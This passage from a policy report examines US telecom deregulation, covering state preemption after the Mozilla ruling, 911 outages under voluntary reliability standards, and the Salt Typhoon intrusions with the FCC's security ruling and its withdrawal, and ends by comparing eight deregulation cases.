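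The judges in Mozilla also faulted the FCC for failing to consider public safety. In the summer of 2018, Verizon had sharply slowed the data connection of a Santa Clara County fire department vehicle that was helping to coordinate the response to a California wildfire, because the department had used up its monthly allowance. Verizon blamed a customer-service mistake. The 2015 rules might not have prevented the slowdown, since it was triggered by how much data the department used, not by what it was sending. The FCC reconsidered the issue in 2020 and left the repeal unchanged.

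The Mozilla ruling did not decide whether any particular state law was valid, so providers challenged state laws one at a time. California had passed its own version of the 2015 neutrality rules in 2018, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2022. In 2021, New York required providers to offer low-income households service at 25 megabits per second for no more than $15 a month, or 200 megabits for no more than $20, with possible exemptions for small companies. The FCC had chosen not to regulate prices in advance even under Title II, so New York's law was in this respect stricter than the federal rules the industry had fought to repeal.

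Trade associations sued over New York's limits on broadband prices and lost on appeal in April 2024. In *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024), the Second Circuit majority pointed out that several of them had lobbied for the information-service label, and declined to save them from the "foreseeable legal consequences of their own strategic decisions". Under Title II, the FCC could have waived price control for broadband and so barred states from imposing it. The information-service label freed providers from federal duties but also removed their best protection against state ones. The law took effect in January 2025. Some households got cheaper service, but others lost a possible provider because AT&T stopped selling its fixed wireless home service in New York rather than offer it at the required prices.

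The Eighth Circuit reasoned differently in 2018, holding in a case about internet telephone service that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of not regulating such services. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, although Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that an agency's policy of not regulating counts as law.

### What Congress can do that an agency cannot

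Congress does not face the same limit, since it has expressly banned local control of cable prices and state control of mobile prices. The Second Circuit used the 1984 cable act as evidence against the providers. Before 1984, cable was as lightly regulated under federal law as broadband is now, and states including New York and New Jersey controlled its prices. Congress would not have needed to forbid such control if light federal regulation had already prevented it. The judges accepted that Congress may be able to leave an industry with no regulator at any level, but said it has to do so openly.

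The difference matters for the executive order on state AI laws, which relies partly on the FCC. In *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, Spiwak calls the FCC "highly unlikely" to succeed in overriding those laws. Its express power to override states covers mainly barriers to entering the telecommunications business, and AI is a general-purpose technology. Spiwak, president of the Phoenix Center, supports a single national framework for AI but thinks Congress has to pass a law. A statute that clearly barred state AI rules would avoid the problem in Mozilla even if it created no federal regulator, though states could still dispute which of their laws it covered.

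Federal deregulation of broadband produced more variation between states, which fits poorly with the uniformity claim. Before the repeal, the 2015 net neutrality rules applied nationwide. Afterward, California, Washington and other states adopted their own rules, and New York set prices. This is a fair argument for a national statute, but not necessarily a light-touch one, since the 2015 rules were national too.

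The Trump administration is now trying to get the same result with money. Its terms for a $1.42 billion broadband grant would prevent California from enforcing state internet regulations for 14 years, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). Trendacosta and Liu (2026) warned in *California*, an appeal to the governor from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the terms covered public-safety and affordability laws as well as net neutrality. California accepted the money in November but said it would stand by its neutrality laws, according to *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026). The state told the federal agency in charge that it did not believe it had to stop enforcing them, according to Law360's *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*.

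## Emergency calls and network outages under voluntary reliability standards

The FCC requires phone companies to report large outages and publishes investigations of the worst ones, so telephone reliability is better documented than most kinds of safety spending. Because most standards for preventing outages are voluntary, these records provide a fairly direct test of the claim that existing law and market incentives ensure safety.

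### Why a phone company may spend too little on reliability

Suppose a phone company could pay $1 million a year for a second route for 911 calls. Without it, there is a one-in-ten chance each year of an outage that would cost the company $4 million in repairs, refunds and lost customers, and cost callers and businesses another $20 million. The second route would save the company an average of $400,000 a year, so the company has no financial reason to buy it. But it would save the company, callers and businesses a combined average of $2.4 million a year, more than twice what it costs.

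The company usually pays for few of the losses an outage causes other people, so it has less reason to buy the second route. AT&T gave affected customers a $5 credit after its mobile network failed in February 2024. That was about the price of a day's service, which is a reasonable refund for a day without a phone but not for a failed 911 call. Lawsuits add little pressure, because state laws and service contracts often limit phone companies' liability for failed 911 calls. Congress extended similar protection to mobile companies in 1999.

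Competition could do less to improve reliability where the company a customer can leave may not be the one at fault. Mobile companies often rely on another company's cables to connect their towers. GAO's *FCC Should Improve Monitoring of Industry Efforts to Strengthen Wireless Network Resiliency* (2017) examined 6,002 mobile outages caused by accidents, natural disasters or deliberate damage between 2009 and 2016. In 87% of them, the failure was in another company's network.

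### Mandatory reports and voluntary standards

Phone companies must generally report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, such as 30,000 customers for half an hour. Most have two hours to notify the FCC and 30 days to file a final report, according to the FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014). The FCC presumes these reports are confidential for national security and competitive reasons, so a customer choosing between two carriers can't look up which one fails more often.

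FCC staff study the reports and discuss trends with the industry. Advisory committees of companies and public officials then write best practices, such as testing generators regularly or running critical circuits along separate routes. Companies face no penalty for ignoring these practices. Six of the 24 companies, agencies and other groups that GAO interviewed called best practices valuable, partly because companies can adapt them as networks change.

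Emergency calling is the main exception to this voluntary approach. Phone companies must deliver 911 calls, though for many years the FCC set few rules on how to keep the 911 network running.

### Internet calling before and after 2005

Companies such as Vonage began selling phone service over broadband in the early 2000s, and the FCC did not at first apply its 911 rules to them. Some of their customers' 911 calls reached an office line at the emergency call center instead of a dispatcher, and others did not go through. In December 2003 the industry reached a voluntary agreement with the national association of 911 officials to improve 911 service.

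In February 2005 burglars shot a couple in Houston. Their teenage daughter dialed 911 on a Vonage phone and heard a recording telling her to use another phone. Texas sued the company, and reports of other failed calls followed. In May the FCC gave internet calling companies 120 days to deliver 911 calls to the right call center, with the caller's number and registered address. It later told companies that missed the deadline to stop accepting new customers in areas where they could not deliver 911 calls this way. Several providers challenged the deadline as unreasonable, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2006.

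Nobody measured how often internet 911 calls failed before and after the rule, so the evidence is limited to a few well-documented cases. Still, the industry had been working under a voluntary agreement for more than a year when the Houston call failed, and the FCC's order set a deadline and a penalty for missing it. The companies were only partly to blame for the delay, because they needed access to 911 equipment that incumbents often controlled, and Congress did not give them a legal right to that access until 2008.

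### The backup-power rule after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina knocked out more than three million phone lines and 38 emergency call centers in August 2005. There is no reliable count of the 911 calls that failed. Loss of electricity was a major cause of the outages, and in May 2007 the FCC ordered all but the smallest phone companies to install backup power that would last 24 hours at central offices, which house switching equipment, and eight hours at cell sites.

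Industry officials predicted that the FCC's backup-power rule could cost mobile companies hundreds of millions of dollars, according to RCR Wireless News' *CTIA files suit against backup-power requirements* (2007). The country had about 200,000 cell sites, according to the same outlet's *Court in holding pattern on challenge to FCC's backup power rule*, so the estimate works out to roughly $1,000 to $4,500 per site. In October 2007 the FCC relaxed the rule by exempting sites where a law, a safety risk or an existing lease prevented a company from installing batteries or a generator. For other sites, a company could instead submit a plan to cover the same area another way.

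CTIA, the mobile industry's trade association, had objected to the original rule and sued to block the revised one, arguing that the FCC lacked the authority to impose it and had not given proper notice. A federal appeals court suspended the rule in February 2008 but never decided whether it was lawful. The rule required companies to file lists of their equipment, and the White House budget office had to approve that requirement. The FCC had made the whole rule depend on that approval, so the court chose to wait for it, as Judge Randolph explained in *CTIA* (2008). Judge Judith Rogers agreed but criticized the FCC for holding back the paperwork at the budget office's request, which delayed "potentially life-saving regulations".

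The budget office then rejected the plan because the FCC had not sought public comment on it, according to Computerwoche's *White House rejects cell-tower backup power plan*. The FCC could have overridden the decision but did not, and the rule never took effect.

The rule would probably have helped only modestly. Power failure was the root or direct cause of about 10% of the mobile outages in GAO's data. In a typical year, the median outage with power failure as its root cause lasted 13 to 26 hours, so an extra eight hours of power would usually have shortened these outages rather than prevented them. Eight hours can still matter a great deal to people who need help during or just after a storm.

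In October 2019, electric companies in California cut power to prevent wildfires, and more than half of the cell sites in Marin County, near San Francisco, stopped working. The next year the state ordered mobile companies to provide 72 hours of backup power in areas with a high risk of fire. A federal ceiling on state reliability rules could have blocked that order, even though there was no federal backup-power rule.

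### The 2012 derecho

On June 29, 2012, a derecho, a fast-moving band of thunderstorms with destructive winds, moved from the Midwest to the Mid-Atlantic. At least 77 emergency call centers serving 3.6 million people lost some of their connections, and 17 of them lost service completely, according to the FCC's *Improving 9-1-1 Reliability* (2013). Four call centers in northern Virginia, near the capital, went down. The FCC counted the call centers and residents affected rather than the number of failed calls.

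The FCC concluded that companies could have avoided many of the 911 failures by following the industry's own best practices. Some critical circuits did not run along separate routes as they should have, and some backup power did not work. NBC Washington reported that a backup generator in Arlington, Virginia, had gone untested since 2011, although internal procedures required monthly tests.

In December 2013 the FCC responded with a binding rule that turned several best practices into duties. Companies that deliver calls to 911 centers must take reasonable measures to keep the service reliable and certify each year that they have checked their circuit routes, backup power and monitoring systems. A company can use other measures if it explains why they are adequate.

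The 911 failures during the derecho are evidence against relying on voluntary standards, but they do not show that heavier regulation is enough. Most of the 911 networks that failed belonged to incumbent telephone companies, which were common carriers with duties to both federal and state regulators. Those companies had no specific, enforceable rule about 911 reliability to follow.

### Software errors that spread across state lines

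Later failures happened in good weather. The head of the FCC's public safety bureau said in 2014 that four major "sunny day" 911 outages had occurred that year and none in earlier years, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC*. Older 911 equipment had to be near the call centers it served. Internet-based systems can route calls for several states from one building, which makes it easier to send calls around local damage but also means a single error can affect many more people.

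| Failure | Duration | People or devices affected | Failed 911 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrado, April 2014 | Up to 6 hours | 11 million people in 7 states | More than 6,600 |
| West Safety, August 2018 | 65 minutes | Areas served by dozens of call centers | 693 in Minnesota alone |
| CenturyLink, December 2018 | 37 hours | Up to 22 million customers in 39 states | At least 886, by the FCC's count |
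| AT&T, February 2024 | At least 12 hours | More than 125 million devices | More than 25,000 |

Intrado, a contractor, handled some part of 911 service for more than 3,000 of the country's roughly 6,000 call centers. The FCC found that in April 2014 a coding error stopped Intrado's Colorado facility from assigning lines to some incoming calls. In Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina, 88% of 911 calls failed during the outage. Intrado had a working backup facility in Miami, but the company's alarms did not alert staff clearly enough, and about six hours passed before it switched the calls over. Service then returned almost at once. The FCC knew of no deaths resulting from the outage.

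The FCC's *911 Governance and Accountability; Improving 911 Reliability* proposed rules to hold every company involved in delivering 911 calls accountable. In 2015 CenturyLink, Verizon and Intrado agreed to pay more than $20 million in total to settle the FCC's investigation into a 911 failure. The FCC could pursue them because they already had a binding duty to deliver 911 calls, but that duty had not prevented the failure.

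Four years later the contractor, by then called West Safety, had another outage after a technician made a mistaken change to its network. CenturyLink, which relied on West Safety to route calls, also had to settle with the FCC. The FCC held both companies responsible for following its 911 rules even when a subcontractor was at fault. Otherwise, a company could avoid blame for an outage by outsourcing the work.

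On December 27, 2018, an equipment failure, made much worse by a configuration error, disrupted a CenturyLink network that carried other companies' calls. About 17 million customers in 29 states lacked reliable access to 911, according to TelecomTV's *FCC issues report on CenturyLink network outage*. The FCC settled the case for $500,000 (Gately 2020, *'Completely Unacceptable' CenturyLink Network Outage Prompts $500,000 FCC Fine*), or about 2 cents for each customer who may have been affected.

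Washington State's regulators counted at least 13,000 failed 911 calls in their state alone over nearly 50 hours, far more than the FCC had found nationwide. They fined CenturyLink $1.315 million, according to the Washington Utilities and Transportation Commission's *State regulators fine CenturyLink more than $1.3 million for 911 outage*. The gap between the counts is so large that the FCC's figure can't be a reliable measure of the harm. The case also shows the value of letting states enforce their own rules, since Washington imposed a larger penalty than the FCC did for the whole country.

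AT&T's outage in February 2024 began when the company made a network change containing a configuration error. All of its mobile voice and 5G data service went down, according to TelecomLead's *FCC Releases Report on February 2024 Nationwide AT&T Wireless Service Outage*. FirstNet, the national network that AT&T runs for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, also went down. AT&T restored FirstNet first but did not tell FirstNet users about the outage until nearly an hour after their service returned, according to the Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*.

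The FCC found that AT&T had not followed best practices on testing, reviewing and approving changes before making them, according to TechRadar's *The FCC reveals what was behind the AT&T outage*. The agency referred the case to its enforcement staff for possible rule violations. But when the FCC (2024) advised the rest of the industry, it repeated voluntary practices that it said had existed "for almost a decade or more". AT&T had the money and expertise to follow these practices, and an outage on this scale was bound to embarrass it, but that was evidently not enough to make it follow them.

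### The voluntary disaster agreement, 2016–2022

In 2013, after Hurricane Sandy, the FCC proposed to publish the share of each mobile company's cell sites that kept working in a disaster. Customers could then compare companies, which would give the companies a reason to compete on reliability. The proposal did not require any particular level of performance. Companies objected that the figures would be misleading because they would not reflect the service available to customers.

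In April 2016, CTIA and five mobile companies offered a voluntary agreement in place of an FCC proposal. During disasters, the companies would let customers of a failed network roam onto a working one and would lend each other equipment. They would also help local governments and customers prepare. They agreed to let the FCC publish the number of failed cell sites in each county, but only as a total for all companies. The FCC accepted the agreement and dropped its proposal that December, so customers still could not compare companies.

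A year later GAO found that neither the industry nor the FCC had set out how to measure whether the agreement worked. The FCC did not plan to track even the number of roaming requests companies made and granted. Seven of the groups GAO interviewed, including mobile companies, said the agreement mostly described what companies already did. An emergency manager in a state hit by Hurricane Matthew in 2016 had never heard of the agreement. The FCC accepted GAO's recommendations for better monitoring, but its responses "were all conditional", according to Next TV's *GAO Recommends FCC Better Monitor Voluntary Wireless Net Resiliency*.

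In the first days after Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, 95% of cell sites there were out of service, and about 85% were still out two weeks later. Four companies opened their networks to one another's customers, as planned under the agreement. But roaming is useful only where some company's tower still works, and the storm had destroyed much of the power grid and cable network that all the companies needed. Eight hours of backup power would not have helped for long either, so Maria is weak evidence for or against voluntary standards.

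Hurricane Michael, which hit the Florida Panhandle in October 2018, was a fairer test because some networks recovered much faster than others. The FCC investigated and blamed the slow restoration on fragile cable connections, inadequate roaming arrangements and poor coordination with power crews and local governments, according to All Things FirstNet's *FCC Releases Report on Communication Impacts of Hurricane Michael* (2019). Some repair work also caused new outages.

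At least tens of thousands of customers waited days longer than necessary for service because their companies delayed arranging roaming with competitors. The companies in the agreement had praised it warmly, but the FCC's investigators wrote that this praise "simply does not ring true", Urgent Communications reported. A company may hesitate to send its customers to a rival because it has to pay for the roaming and because roaming shows those customers that the rival's network is working.

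In June 2022 the FCC made the agreement mandatory for every company that runs its own mobile network. The FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2022) requires companies to sign roaming agreements before a disaster, test them and report afterward on how they worked. Small companies said they lacked the staff to comply in an emergency, and the FCC answered that they could do most of the work beforehand. AT&T and others worried that fixed rules would limit how companies responded to disasters.

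Verizon raised the problem of free riding, in which a company has less reason to strengthen its own network if its customers can always roam onto a sturdier one. The FCC's rule addresses this by requiring the company to try to restore its own network first and by letting the other company refuse roaming that would harm the other company's customers. The FCC expected the rule to add little cost for many companies, since the largest already followed the voluntary version.

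This sequence of events is good evidence that a voluntary promise can fail when a company most needs to keep it, but weaker evidence that the mandatory version works better. The FCC extended the compliance deadline to May 2024, and any comparison between storms must account for their strength and path.

### Improvements without mandates

Phone companies spend their own money on reliability. AT&T has said it has invested more than $600 million in its disaster recovery program, which keeps trailers of network equipment ready to replace damaged facilities. The industry's total spending is unknown. In the dispute over the backup-power rule, CTIA argued that companies' existing flexible disaster plans suited their networks better than a uniform requirement would, Computerwoche reported.

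Some improvements also came before any rule required them. Verizon said it fixed problems soon after the derecho and that its performance in Hurricane Sandy four months later showed substantial progress, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FCC faults carriers for 9-1-1 service outages during storm*. The FCC was already investigating the company. In December 2012 the four largest mobile companies promised to let customers text 911 by May 2014, and they met the deadline. The FCC was proposing to require the same service from all mobile companies, so the threat of a rule may have helped here too.

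Mandates also create problems beyond the price of equipment. Some rooftops cannot hold heavy batteries, and local rules can make generators hard to install. Several groups told GAO that a backup-power requirement could discourage companies from adding cell sites, which would leave fewer neighboring sites to take over when one failed.

### Are outages becoming more common?

The available data do not show clearly whether phone service has become more or less reliable. The number of reported mobile outages caused by accidents, disasters or deliberate damage rose from 189 in 2009 to 1,079 in 2016, but most of that rise came by 2011. FCC officials attributed the increase partly to growth in customers and equipment and partly to better reporting.

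The reporting threshold can create an upward trend in reported outages. If a cable cut interrupts service for 20,000 customers for half an hour, that is 600,000 user-minutes, so the company does not have to report it. If the number of customers in the area doubles, the same cut amounts to 1.2 million user-minutes and becomes reportable, although the cable is no less reliable. The threshold also leaves out many rural outages. The FCC usually suspends ordinary outage reports in areas where it collects separate disaster reports, so the data undercount the effects of the worst storms.

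The number of failed 911 calls in major outages is also a poor measure of whether reliability has changed over time. More calls failed in AT&T's 2024 outage than in Intrado's 2014 outage, but AT&T's outage also affected far more people. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that investigators kept finding preventable errors for which the industry already had a standard.

### Tighter and looser reporting in 2025 and 2026

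For nearly two decades, companies could choose whether to send the FCC daily reports on their networks during disasters. Since February 2025 those reports have been mandatory for cable, mobile, landline and internet phone companies. In March 2025 the FCC proposed updating its 911 reliability rules to cover newer internet-based systems.

The FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026), adopted in May, makes disaster reporting easier. For companies that file by hand, it replaces up to ten worksheets with a single form and adds a one-click option for days when nothing has changed. It drops the final report and exempts companies that do not run their own networks. But it extends the reporting duty to public safety networks such as FirstNet, whose users learned late about the outage in 2024. Mobile companies and rural providers supported the simpler forms because they would leave staff more time for repairs.

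These changes affect what companies must report to the FCC during a disaster, not how much backup power or spare capacity they must have. A 2021 rule lets state and federal agencies that need the information see individual companies' reports, but the public still sees only combined figures.

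## Network security under voluntary standards and the Salt Typhoon intrusions

The FCC also relied mainly on voluntary standards to keep intruders out of phone networks. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into American carriers. The FCC gave carriers a legal duty to secure their networks in January 2025 and withdrew it ten months later. That was too soon to tell whether the duty would have worked, but its supporters and opponents had to explain what they thought voluntary security had achieved.

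### Advisory councils and a few binding duties

An FCC advisory council wrote best practices for network security, and a separate industry center passed warnings between companies and the government. In 2014, FCC Chairman Wheeler said that companies should take the lead and that the agency would turn to other options if they failed.

The best-known voluntary standard is the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It describes results an organization should aim for but lets the organization choose the methods. In 2022 CTIA said that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile followed practices in line with the framework, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Salt Typhoon later got into AT&T and Verizon. No regulator was checking the companies' practices, and a company can truthfully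 say it shares such general goals while neglecting particular precautions.

Carriers did have some binding duties. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires them to build their networks so that police with a court order can wiretap a customer. Section 105 requires carriers to ensure that interceptions within their "switching premises" happen only with legal authority. The FCC's rules under it dealt largely with carriers' own staff, who had to follow set procedures and keep records of each wiretap.

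Phone companies also have to protect customer records, such as whom a person calls, and report breaches. In 2017 Congress canceled FCC rules that would have required internet providers to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data. Securities rules require public companies to disclose breaches that matter to investors, and many states require companies to take reasonable steps to protect personal data. None of these duties sets minimum standards for the security of a whole phone network.

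### What the intruders took

In a joint statement on November 13, 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies. The agencies said the hackers had also obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that police had sought under court orders.

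The hackers collected communications from the phones of Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, according to The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*. China has denied responsibility. Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security adviser, said the hackers could locate millions of people at will but had probably taken the communications of fewer than 100 people, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

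By early December 2024, the White House had counted at least eight American companies and dozens of countries affected by the Salt Typhoon intrusions. The campaign had been under way for up to two years and had gone undetected for months. A ninth company found the intruders only after the government told carriers what to look for.

Neuberger said companies were still neglecting basic precautions. At one company, a single administrator's account had access to more than 100,000 routers, the machines that direct network traffic. Many companies also kept poor records of activity on their systems, and the hackers erased some evidence of what they did, so officials may never know the full extent of the breach.

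Neuberger was campaigning for new FCC rules at the time, so she had a reason to stress the companies' failings. But the FCC majority that later withdrew the security duty gave a similar account, writing that the hackers had used publicly known flaws and "other avoidable weaknesses" rather than newly discovered ones.

Competition put little visible pressure on the carriers. AT&T and Verizon each gained roughly half a million monthly-contract phone customers in the last quarter of 2024, when the breach was front-page news. They might have gained more without the breach, but customers who wanted a safer carrier had almost no way to compare carriers' security. As with outages, most of the harm fell on people other than the companies' shareholders.

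Lawsuits and data-protection rules had more effect than voluntary standards, at least at T-Mobile. After a 2021 breach exposed data on more than 76 million people, the company agreed to pay $350 million to settle customers' claims and to spend another $150 million on security. In September 2024 it settled an FCC investigation of several breaches by agreeing to pay a $15.75 million penalty and spend the same amount on security. Two months later T-Mobile said that intruders had tried to enter from another company's network and that it had stopped them before they reached sensitive customer data. This fits the view that existing law can improve security, although the evidence is T-Mobile's account of its own defenses, and the spending followed a very large breach.

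### The FCC creates a duty and withdraws it

On January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office, the FCC voted three to two to reinterpret section 105 of the wiretap law. It reasoned that a carrier can't ensure that only authorized people intercept calls if hackers can get into its network. It therefore ruled that carriers had a duty to prevent all unauthorized interception, including in how they managed their entire networks. The FCC said carriers would be unlikely to comply without measures such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and requiring a second proof of identity at login, according to GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2026).

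The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to write and carry out cybersecurity plans and confirm them to the agency each year.

The Sixth Circuit's broadband ruling two weeks earlier had denied the FCC most common-carrier powers over internet providers. But the wiretap law defines a carrier more broadly, and the FCC had applied it to broadband providers since 2005.

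Three trade associations, CTIA, USTelecom and the cable industry's NCTA, asked the FCC in February to cancel the ruling. The agency, under its new chairman, Brendan Carr, voted two to one on November 20, 2025, to cancel it and also dropped the proposed rules.

The majority's legal objections were fairly strong. The 1994 wiretap law mentions only "switching premises", while the ruling covered the whole network. Most courts have also read "interception" to mean capturing a message as it travels, so the law may not cover stored records. And the majority concluded that the FCC could enforce the law only through formal rules, which the agency had not written. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, answered that a duty to "ensure" lawful interception plainly includes a duty to keep hackers out.

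These objections don't explain why the FCC also abandoned the proposed rules, which relied partly on other laws and would have gone through public comment. The agency never published the proposal in the Federal Register, so the comment period never began. Gomez said she had offered to work on a bipartisan version and that the majority had declined.

The majority also argued that the ruling would do little for security because it set no priorities among weaknesses and applied equally to national carriers and small rural ones. In the majority's view, companies might spend money on compliance that would have done more good elsewhere. The trade associations said in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that withdrawal would preserve the agility companies need against complex threats.

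Carr added that no intelligence official had encouraged him to vote for the ruling in January, and that he had heard the ruling would discourage companies from cooperating. But Neuberger had publicly urged all five commissioners to support mandatory standards. Cooperation has some value, since the ninth company found its intruders with the government's help. Gomez accepted that cooperation was useful but argued that "handshake agreements without teeth" would leave no standard by which to judge a company after the next breach.

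In August 2025 the FCC had ordered companies with licenses for undersea cables to write and carry out cybersecurity plans, much like those it declined to require of phone companies. It said its authority over cables was clearer and that it had taken public comments first.

### What the carriers promised

In place of the ruling, the FCC pointed to commitments that the trade associations had described in a letter on October 16, 2025. The associations said carriers were fixing known flaws faster, tightening access to their systems, searching harder for intruders and sharing more information with one another and the government. The FCC called this a "significant change" from January.

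The letter said companies had taken these steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk". The FCC's account of the letter gives no spending figures or deadlines and often refers only to "some" carriers, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular company has kept its promises.

Several of the promised steps resemble those in the January ruling, so the two sides disagreed less about the right precautions than about whether a regulator should be able to enforce them. The timing also weakens the FCC's conclusion that cooperation had worked, because carriers made many of these improvements while the ruling was in force and shortly after what officials called the worst telecommunications hack in American history. The breach, the ruling or the threat of further rules could have prompted them. The improvements also do not show that the legal duty worked, because there is no sign that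 the FCC enforced it against anyone.

### Developments since the withdrawal

It is still unclear whether the hackers are gone. In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said he was getting conflicting information on this, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*. A speaker at a hearing that month complained that two companies had refused a request for information about their response, according to remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. Federal officials still described the group as a threat in September 2026.

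In July 2026 GAO decided that the FCC's withdrawal was itself a rule, which the agency should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The FCC had argued that it was only restoring the earlier law. GAO's decision doesn't bring back the January duty, but it could let Congress use a fast procedure to overturn the withdrawal, subject to a presidential veto.

Congress has so far shown more interest in voluntary standards. Warner and Cruz introduced a bill in September to create a working group of companies, experts and agencies (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The group would write voluntary best practices within 18 months of the bill's passage and update them every two years or after a major incident. Cruz said federal mandates would quickly become outdated.

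The bill would add a certificate from an independent assessor, which earlier voluntary standards lacked. Customers could compare carriers if companies sought the certificate and published the results, but a company with weak security could choose not to apply. Warner called the bill "a good start". Ten months earlier, he and Wyden had written to the administration, asking it to encourage the FCC to keep mandatory minimum standards.

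CISA commissioned a 2022 report on phone security and then withheld it. The privacy group EPIC obtained the report by suing the agency and published it in November 2026. The report warned of "major structural vulnerabilities", including in an old system that phone networks use to communicate with one another. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon breach.

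That is doubtful. Two former officials cited in Gallagher (2026), *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, said the hackers did not use the old system to get into American networks. Congress has also not imposed such standards in the two years since the breach became public. But the report shows that the government knew of serious weaknesses while it was relying on companies to fix them, and kept the public from finding out.

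### Breaches under binding rules

Binding rules do not guarantee good security either. Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system, had to follow federal security rules for medical data. In February 2024, hackers got in through a system that did not require multi-factor authentication and exposed data on about 190 million people. The federal rules required reasonable safeguards but did not specifically require multi-factor authentication, so the breach is better evidence against vague rules than against binding rules in general.

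Salt Typhoon also breached a government network, that of one state's Army National Guard, and stayed in it for about nine months in 2024. CISA (2025) and its foreign partners later warned of related Chinese activity against critical infrastructure in many sectors and on several continents.

Even outright restrictions can leave gaps. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned companies kept equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One company's network appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, though this alone does not show that the company helped the hackers.

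The American trade associations argue that no private company can defend itself alone against a government with nearly unlimited resources. A determined state might well have broken into some carriers under any rules, but better precautions could have limited how far the hackers got and helped companies notice them sooner. The cost of those precautions is hard to estimate because carriers keep most of their security budgets secret. Figures such as T-Mobile's become public mainly through settlements, so researchers can't compare spending before and after a rule or between companies.

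Britain will eventually offer a better comparison. A government review concluded in 2019 that phone companies there had too little commercial reason to invest in security. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 made them legally responsible for identifying and reducing security risks, and detailed regulations took effect in October 2022. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand evidence from companies and fine them up to 10% of their turnover, or £100,000 a day while a failure continues. An official code sets out specific measures, and the largest companies had until March 2024 to complete the first and have until March 2028 to complete the hardest.

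There is no clear evidence yet that the British law has made networks more secure, or that it has failed to. Much of the American breach took place before the first British deadline, so comparing the two countries over those years reveals little about the law's effect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in August 2025 that it had seen some of the same Chinese activity in the United Kingdom, but it did not name the organizations affected. A lack of reported breaches at British phone companies would be weak evidence that their networks were secure, since the American carriers went months without noticing theirs.

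## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far they apply to AI

The federal government removed or declined to impose very different rules in the eight cases, and researchers have studied some cases far more closely than others. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that the policy caused the results.

| Case | Removed or withheld | Kept or added | Competition | Consolidation | Reliability | Safety spending | Causal evidence |
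|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable, 1984 | Local price control | Local franchises; ban on telephone companies | Rare; one cable company in most towns | Rose over time | Not measured | Not measured | Fairly good on prices |
| Mobile, 1993 | State control of prices and entry | Interconnection; spectrum cap until 2003 | Strong | Six national carriers in 2001, three now | Fewer dropped calls, 2001–02 | Mostly unknown | Fair on new entry, weak on price control |
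| Local telephone, 1996 | State barriers to entry; leased switching in 2005 | Interconnection; number portability | Grew until 2005, then came mainly from cable | Seven Bells became three companies | Not measured | Not measured | Disputed |
| Radio, 1996 | National ownership limit | Looser local limits | Little harm to listeners, some to advertisers | A third or more of owners disappeared | Failed warning in Minot | Unknown; fewer staff at night | Good on variety and advertising |
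| Online platforms, 1996–98 | Most liability for users' posts; new internet taxes | Copyright takedowns; children's privacy | Open at first, weak later in search | Very high in search | Not measured | Large but voluntary | Fair on narrow questions |
| Broadband, 2002–2025 | Common-carrier duties, on and off | Disclosure; state rules | Grew, mainly through new technology | Cable companies merged under both labels | Not measured | Not measured | Weak |
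| Emergency calls | Backup-power rule; most reliability standards | 911 delivery; outage reports | Little help to reliability | Few 911 contractors | Repeated preventable failures | Unknown; some duties after disasters | Case studies only |
| Network security | Minimum standards, except for ten months in 2025 | Wiretap and customer-data laws | Little help to security | Not studied | Not at issue | Mostly secret; rose at T-Mobile after breaches | Case studies only |

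Researchers know much more about prices and ownership than about reliability or safety.

### Making room for rivals

Lifting a rule helped customers most when the government also made room for new competitors. In mobile service, the FCC auctioned new spectrum and capped how much of it one company could hold. Blair Levin, Hundt's former chief of staff at the FCC, describes two less familiar examples in *Beyond Preemption*, an interview published by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The FCC stopped local telephone companies from charging mobile companies high fees to complete their calls. Levin says that only after this change did AT&T launch the flat-rate plan that helped make mobile phones a mass product. In television, TCI's head, John Malone, had been keeping channels such as CNN off satellite until the 1992 cable law required cable companies to sell the channels they owned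 to satellite services on equal terms. Satellite television then grew, and Levin believes that fear of it pushed cable companies into broadband.

Levin helped carry out some of these policies, and nobody has tested his account against a comparison group. The timing fits his account for mobile service, where prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, but new networks were opening in the same years.

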